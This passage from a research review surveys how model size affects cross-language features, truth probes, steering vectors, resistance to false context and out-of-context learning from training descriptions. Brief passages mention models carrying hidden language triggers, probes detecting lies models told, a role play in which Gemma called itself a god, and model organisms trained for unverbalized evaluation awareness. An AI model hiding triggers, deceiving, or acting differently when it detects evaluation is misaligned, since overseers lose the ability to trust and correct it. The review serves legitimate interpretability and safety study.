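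To measure how common such features are, Lindsey and colleagues compared paragraphs on many topics with their translations. For each layer, they divided the number of features active in both versions by the number active in at least one. If each version activates 1,000 features and 400 are the same, the overlap is 400/1,600, or 0.25. They also calculated the overlap for unrelated paragraphs, to allow for features that respond to almost any text. The overlap between translations was highest in the middle layers. It was higher in Haiku than in a smaller model, especially between Chinese and the two European languages, which use a different script. According to Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025), the proportion of features shared between languages was more than twice as high in Haiku as in the smaller model.

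The result agrees with the finding that English training passages influence Korean and Turkish answers more in larger models. But it comes from only two models, and Anthropic does not give the size of either. Haiku may also have had more or better multilingual training data, or the second network may have captured its features more completely.

### The trend in open models

Some tests on open models also suggest that larger models share more features between languages. *Qwen-Scope* (2026) reports that features for toxic language overlapped somewhat more between languages in Qwen3-8B than in the 1.7-billion-parameter version. *LLM Forensics* (2026) examined models with two hidden triggers, one for French and one for German. In a model with one billion parameters, no feature responded reliably to both triggers. In a model with eight billion, such features appeared in 13 of the 27 layers that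 could be compared. Each test covered a narrow topic and compared only two model sizes.

Gemma 3 shows less change across a wider range of model sizes. *How Far Do Auto-Interpretation Labels Generalize* (2026) compared versions with 1, 12 and 27 billion parameters. At every size, texts with the same meaning shared more features than expected by chance, but a common script led to more overlap than a common language did, so even the largest version was sensitive to how the text was written.

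Differences between model families can be much larger than those between sizes. Bogdanov and Huang (2026), in *Discovering Cross-Language Reasoning Invariance in LLMs with Geometry-Invariant Sparse Autoencoders*, gave five models the same school mathematics problems in six languages. For the problems that a model solved in every language, they measured the share of its active features that were the same in two languages. This share was 87–96 per cent in the 4-billion-parameter Gemma 3 but 4–6 per cent in the 3-billion-parameter Llama 3.2. In Qwen3, it rose from 11–15 per cent in the earliest layers tested to 50–62 per cent in later ones, and the versions with 1.7 and 4 billion parameters gave similar results.

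This range of sizes is too narrow to rule out an effect of scale, but it shows that models can solve the same problems in six languages with very different amounts of sharing between languages. Bogdanov and Huang also trained a second set of features to be more alike across languages. In Gemma, these features scored higher on similarity than the first set, but swapping their values between languages disturbed the output more, so similar features are not always interchangeable.

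Behavioural results are also mixed. *Are Multilingual Models Actually Improving?* (2026) found that the gap between languages in mathematics accuracy fell from 24.7 points in the one-billion-parameter version of Gemma 3 to 4.1 points in the 27-billion-parameter version. Part of this fall is a ceiling effect, because the larger model solved 93 per cent of the problems in the target languages, which left little room for a gap. On harder tasks, in which models act as agents, *OmnilingualGAIA2* (2026) found that the gap between languages did not close as Qwen 3.5 models grew from 27 to 397 billion parameters. Hindi and Japanese were the weakest of the eleven languages at every size.

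### Training mixture, depth and tokenisation

If shared features depended mainly on the training data, changing the mixture of languages should change them. Harrasse, Draye and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing Multilingual Representations in LLMs with Cross-Layer Transcoders*, tested this by training small models on five languages, with English making up between 20 and 90 per cent of the text. They scored each feature by how evenly its activity was spread over the languages:

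H = −Σ p ln p / ln 5

where p is the share of the feature's activity in each language. A feature that is active in only one language scores 0, one that is equally active in two scores 0.43, and one that is equally active in all five scores 1.

In models with 12 layers and about 178 million parameters, the middle layers shared features most evenly across languages, whatever the mix of languages in the training data. The same was true of a model trained on only the four non-English languages. Shared features therefore need neither a very large model nor a dominant language. A model with four layers and 68 million parameters did not show this rise in sharing in its middle layers, which suggests that some minimum size or depth is necessary. But it was trained on simple children's stories rather than web text, so the data may also have contributed.

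More training does not increase feature sharing equally across languages. *Crosscoding Through Time* (2025) tracked features for grammatical agreement in the multilingual model BLOOM from 6 billion to 341 billion training tokens. Hindi and Arabic kept more features of their own, and most of the features Hindi shared with other languages were for punctuation and brackets.

Harrasse and colleagues balanced their tokeniser, which splits text into tokens, across their five languages, but many developers do not. If a language has few entries in the vocabulary, the tokeniser splits its words into small fragments, which the model's early layers have to reassemble. *Alignment without Transfer* (2026) trained models with tokenisers built for 419, 20 or 5 languages, or for a single pair. The more of the vocabulary a language had, the more closely its representations generally matched those of its partner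 language. A comparison between a small and a large model with different tokenisers could therefore show more sharing across languages in the larger one even if size had no effect.

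## Whether probes and steering vectors hold on new data in larger models

Truth makes a good test of robustness because whether a statement is true does not depend on its topic or grammar. If a probe trained on statements about cities has learned to recognise truth, it should also work on statements about Spanish vocabulary. *The Geometry of Truth* (Marks and Tegmark, 2023) tested this on Meta's Llama 2 models with 7, 13 and 70 billion parameters, and introduced the claim that larger models represent truth more linearly and more abstractly.

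### How to find and test a truth direction

Marks and Tegmark used templates to generate simple statements about which country a city is in, what a Spanish word means, and how two numbers between 51 and 99 compare. They made further sets by adding "not" to a statement or joining two statements with "and" or "or". They read the model's activations at the full stop, where copying activations from a true statement into a false one changed whether the model labelled the statement true or false.

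They compared two main ways of finding a truth direction. One takes the difference between the average activations for true and false statements, as when computing a steering vector. The other uses logistic regression, the standard way to train a probe.

Logistic regression and the difference of means can find different directions even with plenty of data. In a toy model with two numbers per activation, let true statements average (1, 0) and false ones (−1, 0), so the difference of means points along the first number. Some other feature, such as how famous the city is, moves both numbers up or down together, giving each a variance of 4 and the pair a covariance of 3. If the noise is normally distributed, logistic regression learns weights proportional to (4, −3), about 37 degrees away from the difference of means. The negative weight cancels part of the other feature, so this probe classifies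 78 per cent of statements correctly, compared with 69 per cent for the difference of means. But steering along (4, −3) would also change the second number, which is unrelated to truth.

A decoding test asks whether the probe classifies new statements correctly. A causal test asks whether moving the activations along the direction changes what the model does. For the causal test, Marks and Tegmark showed the models two Spanish translations labelled as true or false, followed by a third without a label. They added the truth direction to the activations of false statements and calculated

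effect = (D_after − D_false) / (D_true − D_false)

where D is the average probability of the label "TRUE" minus that of "FALSE". An effect of 0 means that nothing changed, and an effect of 1 means that the model called false statements true as confidently as it did genuinely true ones. They also ran the test in the other direction, from true to false.

### Truth in three sizes of Llama 2

Marks and Tegmark first plotted the activations along the directions in which they varied most. In the smallest model, statements comparing two numbers grouped by surface features, such as whether they contained the token "eighty". In the 13-billion-parameter model, true statements separated from false ones, but in opposite directions for "larger than" and "smaller than" statements. In the largest model, both kinds separated in the same direction.

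Probes also transferred better in the larger models. In the two largest, every kind of probe trained only on number comparisons classified more than 95 per cent of the Spanish translations correctly. The probes were detecting more than whether text was likely. Among negated translations, true statements tend to be less likely than false ones (the correlation between truth and likelihood is −0.89), and probes trained to tell likely text from unlikely text did worse than chance on some datasets of this kind.

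The table gives the effects of the causal test on Spanish translations in the two larger models.

| Statements used to find the direction | Method | 13B, false to true | 13B, true to false | 70B, false to true | 70B, true to false |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cities and their negations | Logistic regression | 0.33 | 0.52 | 0.61 | 1.00 |
| Cities and their negations | Difference of means | 0.85 | 0.97 | 0.81 | 0.95 |
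| "Larger than" and "smaller than" | Logistic regression | 0.07 | 0.13 | 0.54 | 1.02 |
| "Larger than" and "smaller than" | Difference of means | 0.26 | 0.53 | 0.66 | 1.03 |
| Likely and unlikely text | Difference of means | 0.70 | 0.54 | 0.68 | 0.27 |

The rows for number comparisons are the best evidence for the abstraction view. Directions learned from both kinds of comparison together had about two to eight times as much effect on Spanish vocabulary in the larger model as in the smaller one. But difference-of-means directions learned from "larger than" statements alone gained little with size. Their effect was nearly the same in both models for changes from false to true (0.71 in the smaller and 0.67 in the larger), and rose only from 0.79 to 1.01 for changes from true to false. With the same method, directions learned from statements about cities and their negations worked about equally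 well at both sizes. At 13 billion parameters, logistic regression directions had much weaker effects than difference-of-means directions, although both kinds of probe classified the translations with similar accuracy.

The last row makes the results harder to interpret in terms of truth, because a direction from text unrelated to facts made false translations look true about as well as most of the truth directions did. Truth and probability correlate at 0.95 in this test set, so some interventions may have worked by making a wrong translation look probable. The negated translations would have been a harder test.

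### Why probes fail on negated statements

Earlier researchers had found that truth probes trained on affirmative statements failed when they added "not". Bürger, Hamprecht and Nadler (2024), in *Truth is Universal*, explain this failure with two directions. They approximate the activation for a statement as

a = μ + τ·t_G + τ·p·t_P

where μ is the average for the topic, τ is +1 for true statements and −1 for false ones, and p is +1 for affirmative statements and −1 for negated ones. The general direction t_G always points from false to true. The direction t_P does so for affirmative statements but points the other way for negated ones.

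A probe trained on affirmative statements learns the direction t_G + t_P, because true and false statements differ along both t_G and t_P. For negated statements, true and false differ along t_G − t_P. If t_G and t_P are perpendicular, the projection of this difference onto the probe's direction is proportional to |t_G|² − |t_P|². The projection is zero when t_G and t_P are equally long, so the probe performs at chance on negated statements, and negative when t_P is longer, so the probe is systematically wrong.

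When Bürger and colleagues trained on both affirmative and negated statements, they could separate a general truth direction (t_G) from one that depends on whether the statement is negated (t_P). The general direction also worked on new topics and on statements with "and" or "or", neither of which was in the training data. Their classifier got 94 per cent of simple statements right and detected 95 per cent of lies that models told in more realistic scenarios.

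Bürger and colleagues found the same two directions in Llama 3 8B, Gemma 7B and Llama 2 13B, so a general truth direction does not require 70 billion parameters. This seems to conflict with the plots by Marks and Tegmark, in which the two kinds of number comparison pointed in opposite directions at 13 billion parameters. But those plots show only the directions with the most variation, whereas Bürger and colleagues used the truth labels to search for theirs. A smaller model could have a general truth direction that accounts for less variation than its other features. If so, larger size would make truth more prominent, but not necessarily more abstract.

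The training data could also be responsible. *Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models* (Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues, 2025) trained a one-layer transformer on data in which true statements appeared alongside other true statements and false ones alongside false ones, so recognising a falsehood helped to predict what came next. The network first memorised individual facts and only much later began to separate true from false linearly. Even a tiny network can therefore develop a truth direction from suitable data, but this toy setting cannot show how many sentence forms such a direction would cover.

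### Whether the probe or the model has failed

The negation results show that a probe can fail to transfer because of how it was trained. The models had a direction that separated true from false in both affirmative and negated statements, but nothing in the affirmative training set favoured that direction. Training a second probe on the new data tests for this. If the second probe succeeds where the first fails, the activations still contain the information, but the first probe used the wrong direction. If both fail, the activations no longer separate true from false in a form that this kind of probe can detect.

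A newly trained probe can succeed even if the model uses a different direction for each sentence form, so its success doesn't prove that the forms share a representation. Proving that requires finding one direction from several forms and testing it on another, as Bürger and colleagues did.

Haller and colleagues trained new probes in ten models with 1 to 70 billion parameters. These probes did worse on statements with typos or unusual word order than on the original statements, so the problem in those cases was in the activations. They worked as well on negated statements as on the originals, which confirms that the earlier failures on negated statements were due to the probes.

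Haller and colleagues used perplexity to compare models. Perplexity is higher when a model is worse at predicting a text. They plotted how well each probe separated true from false statements against the average perplexity of the altered statements, then fitted a line. A steeper downward slope means less robustness. The table gives the slopes for simple statements in three Llama models. The last column uses the model's own answer when asked whether a statement is correct, with six examples in the prompt.

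| Model | Linear probe | Nonlinear probe | Model's own answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B | −0.49 | −0.45 | −0.71 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | −0.46 | −0.43 | −0.64 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | −0.98 | −1.53 | −0.37 |

The largest of the three models is the least robust when measured with probes but the most robust when measured by its own answers. On harder exam questions, its slope for the nonlinear probe was three times that of the 8-billion-parameter model. Size made little difference in the other two model families tested at more than one size. The slope for the nonlinear probe was −0.07 in Gemma 3 4B and −0.17 in Gemma 3 12B, and −0.68 in OLMo 2 7B and −0.62 in OLMo 2 13B.

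The largest model's slopes may be steep partly because they measure the drop in a probe's score per point of perplexity. Larger models predict text better, so typos may raise their perplexity by fewer points. Suppose a probe's score falls from 0.95 to 0.80 in both a small and a large model, while perplexity rises by 30 points in the small model and by 10 in the large one. The large model's slope is then three times as steep for the same drop. Comparing the drops for the same altered statements would avoid this problem. The results are therefore weak evidence that size makes the concept of truth less robust, and they don't support the claim that size makes it more robust.

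Haller and colleagues also found little sign that familiar topics are more robust, which is a problem for the training-data view. In Llama 3.1 8B, questions on American history had low perplexity but a slope of −1.80, while those on electrical engineering had high perplexity and a slope of only −0.20. However, the history questions were more than ten times as long, and the engineering score started at 0.64, not far above chance, so it had little room to fall.

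### Truth in a long conversation

A truth probe can fail when the context changes, even if the wording of the question stays the same. Lampinen and colleagues told Gemma 3 27B that it was "opposite day" and showed it some reversed answers. Their probe then classified false answers as factual and factual answers as false. The probe may have learned to detect the answer the model was expected to give, which is usually the true one.

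They therefore added opposite-day prompts to the probe's training data, so that it had to find a direction that this trick did not reverse. The new probe still flipped after the conversation about consciousness, and after a role play in which the model praised the spiritual power of chakras and eventually called itself a god. The model's accuracy fell from 78 per cent to zero on questions about chakras, but only from 99 to 95 per cent on general science. When the model wrote a science-fiction story instead, the probe's readings changed much less.

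The flip was clearest at 27 billion parameters, somewhat weaker at 12 billion and nearly absent at 4 billion. Lampinen and colleagues point out that the smallest model may just be worse at following a conversation. If the direction tracks what is true within a role, a model that plays the role better will show a larger flip, even if its concept of truth is no worse. A new probe trained on answers given after many such conversations could show whether the models still represent the real facts along another direction.

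Steering had the same weakness. A vector that pushed the 27-billion-parameter model towards answering "yes" in an empty conversation pushed it towards "no" after the role play about chakras. After the conversation about consciousness, the vector still pushed the model towards "yes".

### How reliable steering is across inputs

Tan, Chanin and colleagues (2024), in *Analysing the Generalisation and Reliability of Steering Vectors*, tested steering on 40 datasets, most of them about traits or opinions, such as an interest in music or a desire for power. Each question had two possible answers. The researchers built a vector for each trait from the activations for the two answers, added it at several strengths, and measured how much the score of the answer showing the trait rose relative to the other. They called the slope of this score difference against the vector's strength "steerability".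 A negative slope means the vector pushes the model away from the trait.

For several traits, almost half the inputs had a negative slope. Some vectors also worked better when the desired answer was labelled "A" or was "Yes", even though the researchers had balanced the labels. These vectors must have captured something about the format as well as the trait.

Tan and colleagues then changed the instructions in the prompt, for example by telling the model that humans were watching it. Traits that were easy to steer under the original instructions mostly stayed easy to steer, with a rank correlation of 0.89 in Llama 2 7B and 0.69 in Qwen 1.5 14B. The correlation was lower in the larger model, but the two models come from different families, so size may not explain the difference.

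The same traits tended to be easy to steer in both models, and also in Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.1 70B. Tan and colleagues conclude that steerability depends mostly on the dataset rather than the model. But a rank correlation cannot rule out an effect of size, because every trait could be easier to steer in the largest model and the traits would still rank in the same order.

A follow-up, *Understanding (Un)Reliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2025), found that steering vectors had the opposite of the intended effect on 29 to 43 per cent of inputs, depending on the type of prompt used to build them. Each vector is the average of many differences between activations, and it worked more reliably when those differences pointed in similar directions. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) also found this, and found that steering worked better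 when the activations for the two behaviours formed clearly separate groups. If larger models represent concepts more linearly, steering could work better in them.

### Steering in models of different sizes

Direct comparisons of model sizes have given conflicting results. *Predicting Where Steering Vectors Succeed* (2026) reports that the average effect of steering grew about 3.4-fold in Pythia models between 160 million and 6.9 billion parameters. Of 23 concepts, the number that met the paper's threshold for steerability rose from five to nine. Both figures levelled off from 2.8 billion parameters. But *Scaling laws for activation steering with Llama 2 models and refusal mechanisms* (2025) tested models with 7, 13 and 70 billion parameters and found that vectors for refusing requests became less effective as model size increased.

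Differences in steering strength may explain part of this disagreement. *Patterns and Mechanisms of Contrastive Activation Engineering* (2025) found that steering had the same maximum effect in Llama 3 8B and 70B. The larger model needed a higher strength to reach that effect, but it also took a higher strength to make it produce gibberish. A study that used one strength for every model size would therefore find a smaller effect in larger models, even if they could be steered equally well.

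A steering vector can produce the desired trait but ruin the text's fluency. *Activation Steering for Synthetic Data Generation* (2026) compared OLMo models with 7 and 32 billion parameters, using a score that combined steering success with the coherence and variety of the text. The smaller model scored significantly higher in eight of 16 combinations of dataset and method, and the larger one in two.

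*When Is a Steerable Concept Representation Real?* (2026) comes closest to testing robustness, because it measured steering on data that was not used to build the vectors. The steering effect showed no detectable trend with size in Qwen3 models up to 14 billion parameters. It was also positive in all five larger models tested, which had 24 to 72 billion parameters, but it was about five times as large in Gemma 2 27B as in a 70-billion-parameter Llama. Size thus seems to help among small models, which may still be acquiring the concepts, but there is no consistent gain beyond a few billion parameters.

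### False and irrelevant context

In *Better and Worse with Scale*, Kukreja, Sah and colleagues (2026) tested robustness without looking inside the models. They studied contextual entrainment, a model's tendency to favor a word just because it appeared in the prompt. They put a short text containing a wrong answer before a factual question and measured how much the text raised that answer's logit. A logit is a word's score before the model converts scores into probabilities. The table shows the average increases for the smallest and largest models in each of two model series, with examples for the question "The capital of Germany is".

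| Text before the question | Cerebras-GPT 111M | Cerebras-GPT 13B | Pythia 410M | Pythia 12B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| False: "The capital of Germany is Munich." | 9.69 | 2.30 | 4.85 | 2.06 |
| Related: "The capital of France is Paris." | 7.06 | 3.90 | 4.78 | 3.69 |
| Irrelevant: "Dolphins are mammals." | 3.02 | 4.61 | 2.09 | 2.72 |
| Random: "Telescope." | 0.82 | 1.97 | 1.68 | 2.78 |

By this measure, the largest Cerebras-GPT model resisted false statements about four times as well as the smallest, but copied random words about twice as much. Pythia shows the same pattern over a narrower range of sizes. The increases roughly follow a power law, aN^b, where N is the number of parameters. In Cerebras-GPT, b is −0.33 for false statements and +0.22 for random words, so a model with ten times as many parameters has an increase about 53 per cent smaller for false statements and about 65 per cent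 larger for random words.

Logits are logarithmic, so the fourfold change for false statements is larger when measured in odds. Raising a word's logit by 9.69 multiplies its odds against an unaffected word by about 16,000, while raising it by 2.30 multiplies them by about 10. After a false statement, the false answer's logit was on average 5.5 higher than the right answer's in the smallest Cerebras-GPT model, but 1.0 lower in the largest.

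Larger models copied random words more, but the random word was further from replacing the right answer in the largest model than in the smallest. After a random word, the right answer's lead over that word was 5.5 in the smallest model and 8.2 in the largest.

These results are behavioural, so they cannot show how the models represent truth. Kukreja and colleagues suggest that one process copies words from the prompt, another filters out content that conflicts with stored knowledge, and both grow stronger with size, but they did not look for either process inside the models. Larger models might also resist false statements because they have learned the particular facts better, but this is unlikely to be the whole explanation. Without any added text, the right answer's lead over the false one was only slightly larger in the Cerebras-GPT model with 6.7 billion parameters (1.12) than in the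 smallest one (0.97), while the boost from a false statement fell from 9.69 in the smallest model to 2.77 in the larger one.

The larger Gemma models, by contrast, changed more after a misleading conversation. A single false sentence before a question influences a model much less than several turns of role play, and the Gemma models had also been trained to hold conversations. Larger models may be better both at rejecting an isolated false claim and at staying in a role that requires them to make false claims.

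## Whether larger models act better on descriptions they were trained on

A model may represent a concept well and still fail to use it, so researchers also test behaviour directly. Berglund and colleagues ran the Pangolin test on models of several sizes, along with similar tests for their six other invented chatbots.

### Seven invented chatbots

Each chatbot has one simple task. Pangolin answers in German, Aardvark gives a country's international calling code, and Raccoon gives the opposite of an adjective. Quokka repeats the same sentence, that it is helpful, harmless and honest. Of the other three, one picks out a name from a text, one judges whether a text is positive or negative, and one answers questions incorrectly.

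Berglund and colleagues first fine-tuned the largest GPT-3 model, with 175 billion parameters, on 300 identical copies of each description. The test prompt included the chatbot's name and an input, such as "What's the weather like?", but not the chatbot's task. The model got at most 6 per cent of the answers right, compared with 2 per cent before fine-tuning, and they attribute the difference to noise in the scoring.

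Replacing the copies with 300 rewordings raised accuracy to 17 per cent. Examples of three further chatbots doing their own tasks could teach a model that descriptions predict behaviour. Adding these examples had no effect without the rewordings, but with both, accuracy reached 37 per cent.

All the comparisons between model sizes used both. The table gives the average accuracy over the seven tasks and the approximate average without Quokka, whose task only requires the model to reproduce a memorised sentence.

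| Model | Parameters | All seven tasks | Without Quokka |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | 330 million | 10% | 2% |
| GPT-3 | 1.3 billion | 14% | 2% |
| GPT-3 | 6.7 billion | 29% | 18% |
| GPT-3 | 175 billion | 37% | 25% |
| LLaMA-1 | 7 billion | 22% | 13% |
| LLaMA-1 | 13 billion | 23% | 11% |

Larger GPT-3 models were clearly more accurate, but the biggest gain was between 1.3 and 6.7 billion parameters. A further 26-fold increase in size added only eight points. Berglund and colleagues report that accuracy also improved with size in LLaMA-1, but only by about one point, and that gain disappears when Quokka is excluded.

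The average also hides large differences between tasks. Antonyms and calling codes account for most of the gap between the smallest and largest GPT-3 models. With this prompt, no GPT-3 model answered in German as Pangolin. The wording of the prompt mattered nearly as much as size. Across five prompt formats, the largest model's accuracy ranged from 19 to 42 per cent, though it outscored the smaller GPT-3 models in all five.

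In a two-step version, the prompt referred to the chatbot only indirectly, for example as the assistant made by the invented company Latent. Separate training documents said that Latent had released Pangolin, so the model had to combine two documents. The larger LLaMA-1 model scored highest, at 9 per cent. With one prompt format, GPT-3 models answered in German most of the time, which is hard to explain unless they had combined the documents. But without the German task, most formats gave scores close to zero. Accuracy again rose with size, but this trend is weak evidence because accuracy was so low and depended so much on the prompt.

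### How much of the gain is out of context

Even the smallest GPT-3 model could learn to state a chatbot's task when asked in a new way, so the small models had not simply failed to memorise the descriptions. They may have failed to connect a description to the prompt, or been unable to do the task. For example, a model that doesn't know Zimbabwe's calling code cannot act as Aardvark, however well it uses its training documents.

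To measure this second problem, Berglund and colleagues put the task description in the prompt, along with examples of other instructions and correct responses. Accuracy was higher than in the out-of-context test at every model size, and it also increased with size. The gap in accuracy between the two tests was wider at 175 billion parameters than at 6.7 billion.

A simple way to interpret these results is to treat success as a product:

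out-of-context accuracy = in-context accuracy × u

where u is how often the model puts a trained description to use. Suppose that in-context accuracy is 40 per cent in a small model and 80 per cent in a large one, while u is 0.5 in both. Out-of-context accuracy then doubles from 20 to 40 per cent, although the larger model is no better at using what it learned from the descriptions. The gap also doubles, from 20 to 40 points, so a widening gap does not mean that larger models are worse at this either.

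The ratio of out-of-context to in-context accuracy is more informative than the gap between them. Out-of-context accuracy rose by a factor of about 1.3 between the two largest GPT-3 models. If in-context accuracy rose by at least the same factor, greater skill at the tasks could explain the whole gain. Berglund and colleagues found no consistent ratio across sizes and suggested repeating the test with less noise and on much larger models.

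They did replicate the trend on another set of tasks, which they chose partly because the 6.7-billion-parameter model did them well when the instructions were in the prompt. A lack of skill is therefore less likely to explain the difference between the two largest models, though the two smallest may still have lacked the skills.

### When descriptions conflict with examples

In *Tell, don't show*, Meinke and Evans (2023) used a task that requires hardly any skill. They fine-tuned models on short profiles of teachers, each beginning with the word "Male" or "Female". In one version, about 80 per cent of teachers from European countries were men and about 80 per cent of those from African countries were women. For some countries, they replaced the profiles with descriptions, such as many differently worded statements that almost all teachers in Italy are women. When asked for a profile of an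 Italian teacher, a model could follow either the European pattern or the description.

The measure compares a model trained on profiles and descriptions with one trained on profiles alone:

effect = s × [ln(F/M) with descriptions − ln(F/M) without]

where F and M are the probabilities of "Female" and "Male", and s is +1 if the description says that the teachers are women and −1 if it says they are men. A positive effect means that the description moved the model in the right direction. Meinke and Evans also made the test harder in three ways, by asking about a country's capital, by describing only some of its cities, and by replacing "male" and "female" in the descriptions with words such as "men" and "women".

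| Test | GPT-3 330M | GPT-3 1.3B | GPT-3 6.7B | GPT-3 175B | Llama 2 7B | Llama 2 13B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.31 | 0.18 | 0.36 | 0.52 | 1.46 | 0.99 |
| Prompt names the capital | 0.08 | 0.12 | 0.09 | 0.31 | 0.35 | 0.46 |
| Descriptions name only cities | 0.18 | 0.24 | 0.15 | 0.22 | 0.45 | 0.30 |
| Descriptions avoid "male" and "female" | 0.02 | 0.13 | 0.29 | 0.35 | 1.06 | 0.37 |

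In the original test, even the smallest model responded slightly to the descriptions. If the profiles alone would lead a model to make 20 per cent of Italian teachers women, an effect of 0.31 raises this to 25 per cent and an effect of 0.52 raises it to 30 per cent. A model that followed the description would make about 90 per cent of them women, which requires an effect of 3.6. The largest GPT-3 model has about 500 times as many parameters as the smallest, but the effect was less than twice as large. Meinke and Evans point out that this is a much smaller increase than on many other benchmarks. In Llama 2, the effect was larger for the smaller model.

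Some of the harder tests seem to give more support to the abstraction view. In GPT-3, the effect grew about fourfold with model size when the prompt named the capital, and from almost nothing to 0.35 when the descriptions avoided "male" and "female". Matching words should help less in these tests, so larger models may be better at using the meaning. However, the effect did not grow with size when the descriptions named only cities, and in Llama 2 it shrank with size when they avoided "male" and "female".

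The small models may also have needed more evidence that the descriptions were useful. Meinke and Evans ran another version with accurate descriptions of countries that did appear in the profiles. In the test without "male" and "female", the effect in the smallest GPT-3 model rose from 0.02 to 0.31, close to the 0.38 in the largest. In the original test, the effects in the two models were almost equal, at 0.61 and 0.64.

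### Task success and shifts in probability

Meinke and Evans expected, from the results of Berglund and colleagues, that larger models would rely more on descriptions, but they found no strong evidence for this. The two studies do not necessarily conflict, because the same shift in log-odds can produce very different gains in accuracy. Suppose that training on a description adds 2 to the log-odds of the right behaviour in both a small and a large model. If the small model starts at −4, its probability of success rises from 2 to 12 per cent. If the large model starts at −1, because it is better at the task, its probability rises from 27 to 73 per cent.

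Another difference is that the teacher profiles compete with the descriptions, while nothing in the chatbot experiment does. A larger model might learn both the profiles and the descriptions more thoroughly, so that the two improvements cancel out.

The teacher experiment is the better evidence on whether size changes how strongly models use descriptions, because choosing between two words takes little skill. It suggests that the change is small. The chatbot experiment is closer to the practical question of whether a larger model will do what a training document describes, and larger GPT-3 models did so more often.

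Even when a model rarely acts on a description, later training can amplify that weak tendency. In the one-step test, LLaMA-1 7B answered in German only 9 per cent of the time. Berglund and colleagues also trained the model further with reinforcement learning, which strengthens whatever behaviour earns a reward. The prompts asked for film reviews by Pangolin and didn't mention German, but a reply in German earned 10 points, while a positive review earned up to 1. After 500 training steps, a model that had seen the Pangolin descriptions replied in German 88 per cent of the time, while a model trained without them never found the larger reward.

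### Reliable and unreliable definitions

Real training data contain both true and false descriptions, so a model would benefit from relying more on trustworthy sources. In *Implicit meta-learning may lead language models to trust more reliable sources*, Krasheninnikov et al. (2023) tested whether models learn to do this. They gave famous people meaningless aliases, such as "xyz" for Cleopatra, and fine-tuned models on definitions of the aliases and on questions and answers about them. Each definition began with a random string as a tag, one for definitions that agreed with the answers and another for definitions that contradicted them.

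In the next stage, the models saw definitions of new aliases, each marked with one of the two tags, but no questions about them. All these definitions were correct. When Krasheninnikov and colleagues then asked about the new aliases, the models did better on those whose definitions had the reliable tag. The models had learned to predict the text of both kinds of definition equally well, so the difference was in how they used the content.

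In the Pythia series, this preference became noticeable at one billion parameters and was stronger in larger models. Among GPT-Neo models, too, only the larger ones showed it, and only the largest did on a harder set of questions about films and books. Krasheninnikov and colleagues had expected size to matter, because the task depends on facts that small models may not have learned. A model that hasn't learned where Socrates lived cannot detect that defining "abc" as Socrates conflicts with an answer placing "abc" in the UK.

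Another version of the experiment required no such knowledge. Each alias stood for a number from 0 to 99, and the questions asked whether that number was in a list of eight numbers. A network with 19 million parameters, excluding those that represent its vocabulary, learned a weak but statistically clear preference for the reliable tag. The threshold at one billion parameters therefore probably reflects what the models knew, rather than small models being generally unable to distinguish sources.

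One result doesn't fit the idea that the models had learned to trust the reliable tag. When Krasheninnikov and colleagues asked directly whom an alias stood for, the main model, with 2.8 billion parameters, did better on definitions with a new tag than on those with the reliable one. They could not explain this.

With the standard word order, their linear probe could not identify, from the model's activations during a question, which tag the alias's definition had carried. The model is therefore unlikely to retrieve the tag when it answers. More likely, the preference arises during training, because the tag changes how learning the definition updates the model's parameters.

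### Evidence from newer models

Evans now says the 2023 papers studied weaker models but remain useful for their experimental designs. Studies of newer models have mostly addressed different questions and compared fewer model sizes.

In *Out-of-Context Abduction*, Imran, Lamb and Atkinson (2025) reversed the Pangolin test. They fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o and the smaller GPT-4o mini on descriptions of three chatbots, then showed each model a conversation in which it appeared to have given one chatbot's typical replies, and asked for its name. GPT-4o already called itself Pangolin 49 per cent of the time before seeing any replies, and did so at least 84 per cent of the time after one or more German replies. It failed to identify the other two chatbots, one that gives wrong yes-or-no answers and one that uses words beginning with vowels. GPT-4o mini showed no sign of being able to identify any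 of the three.

Imran and colleagues then trained the models in seven rounds to use more and more words beginning with vowels. A GPT-4o model that had seen the descriptions reached 50 per cent after four rounds, while one that had not seen them needed all seven. The descriptions made the behaviour easier for GPT-4o to learn, as with LLaMA-1 and the German reviews, but made no significant difference to GPT-4o mini.

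Imran and colleagues conjecture that GPT-4o did better because it has more parameters. But the sizes of both models are unknown, and their training may also differ.

Models from 2024 with seven or eight billion parameters can draw some conclusions from statements they saw only in training. Shaki, La Malfa and colleagues (2025), in *Out-of-Context Reasoning in Large Language Models*, added new tokens to a model's vocabulary and trained only the vectors for those tokens. They used statements such as "a is smaller than b" and "b is smaller than c" for training, then asked the model whether a is smaller than c. The models mostly did better than chance, but not consistently.

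An earlier version of the study, *Understanding the Logical Capabilities of Large Language Models via Out-of-Context Representation Learning* (2025), gives detailed scores for Llama 3 8B and Mistral 7B. When the training data included both true and false statements, Llama was right 61 per cent of the time about items two places apart in the order and 90 per cent about items nine places apart. Training had arranged the new vectors much like those for ordinary numbers, so distant items were easier to tell apart. Longer distances should have been harder if the model worked through the statements one by one when answering. Shaki and colleagues conclude that most of the reasoning happened during training.

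When the statements were in the prompt instead, Llama was right only 37 to 39 per cent of the time, which is worse than guessing. In-context accuracy is therefore not always an upper limit on out-of-context accuracy, which is a problem for the product formula above. The two models are almost the same size, so the study cannot show whether larger models would do better.

In *Programming by Backprop*, Cook (2025) trained models on instructions, such as a procedure's source code, and tested whether the models could carry them out. One instruction could replace up to 100 worked examples, but the models followed instructions less reliably after training on them than when given them in the prompt.

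Researchers also train models on invented documents to give them a known behaviour for safety tests. *AuditBench* (2026) uses 40,000 documents for each behaviour and scores how strongly a model shows it on a scale of 1 to 10. Such a scale could detect partial effects that counting right and wrong answers would miss. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) uses documents to teach a model to output a particular marker, but trains only one size, Qwen3.5-27B. *Technical Manual for Toolkit for Confidence-Corpus Consistency, Corpus Absorption and Rule Learning* (2026) covers several small models, from about 100 million to 1.5 billion parameters.

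Of these studies, only the three from 2023 report how the effect of descriptions changes across more than two model sizes, and they used model families from 2023 or earlier. For newer models, the evidence that size helps comes mainly from comparing GPT-4o with GPT-4o mini.

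## Whether larger models infer unstated rules and traits from training examples

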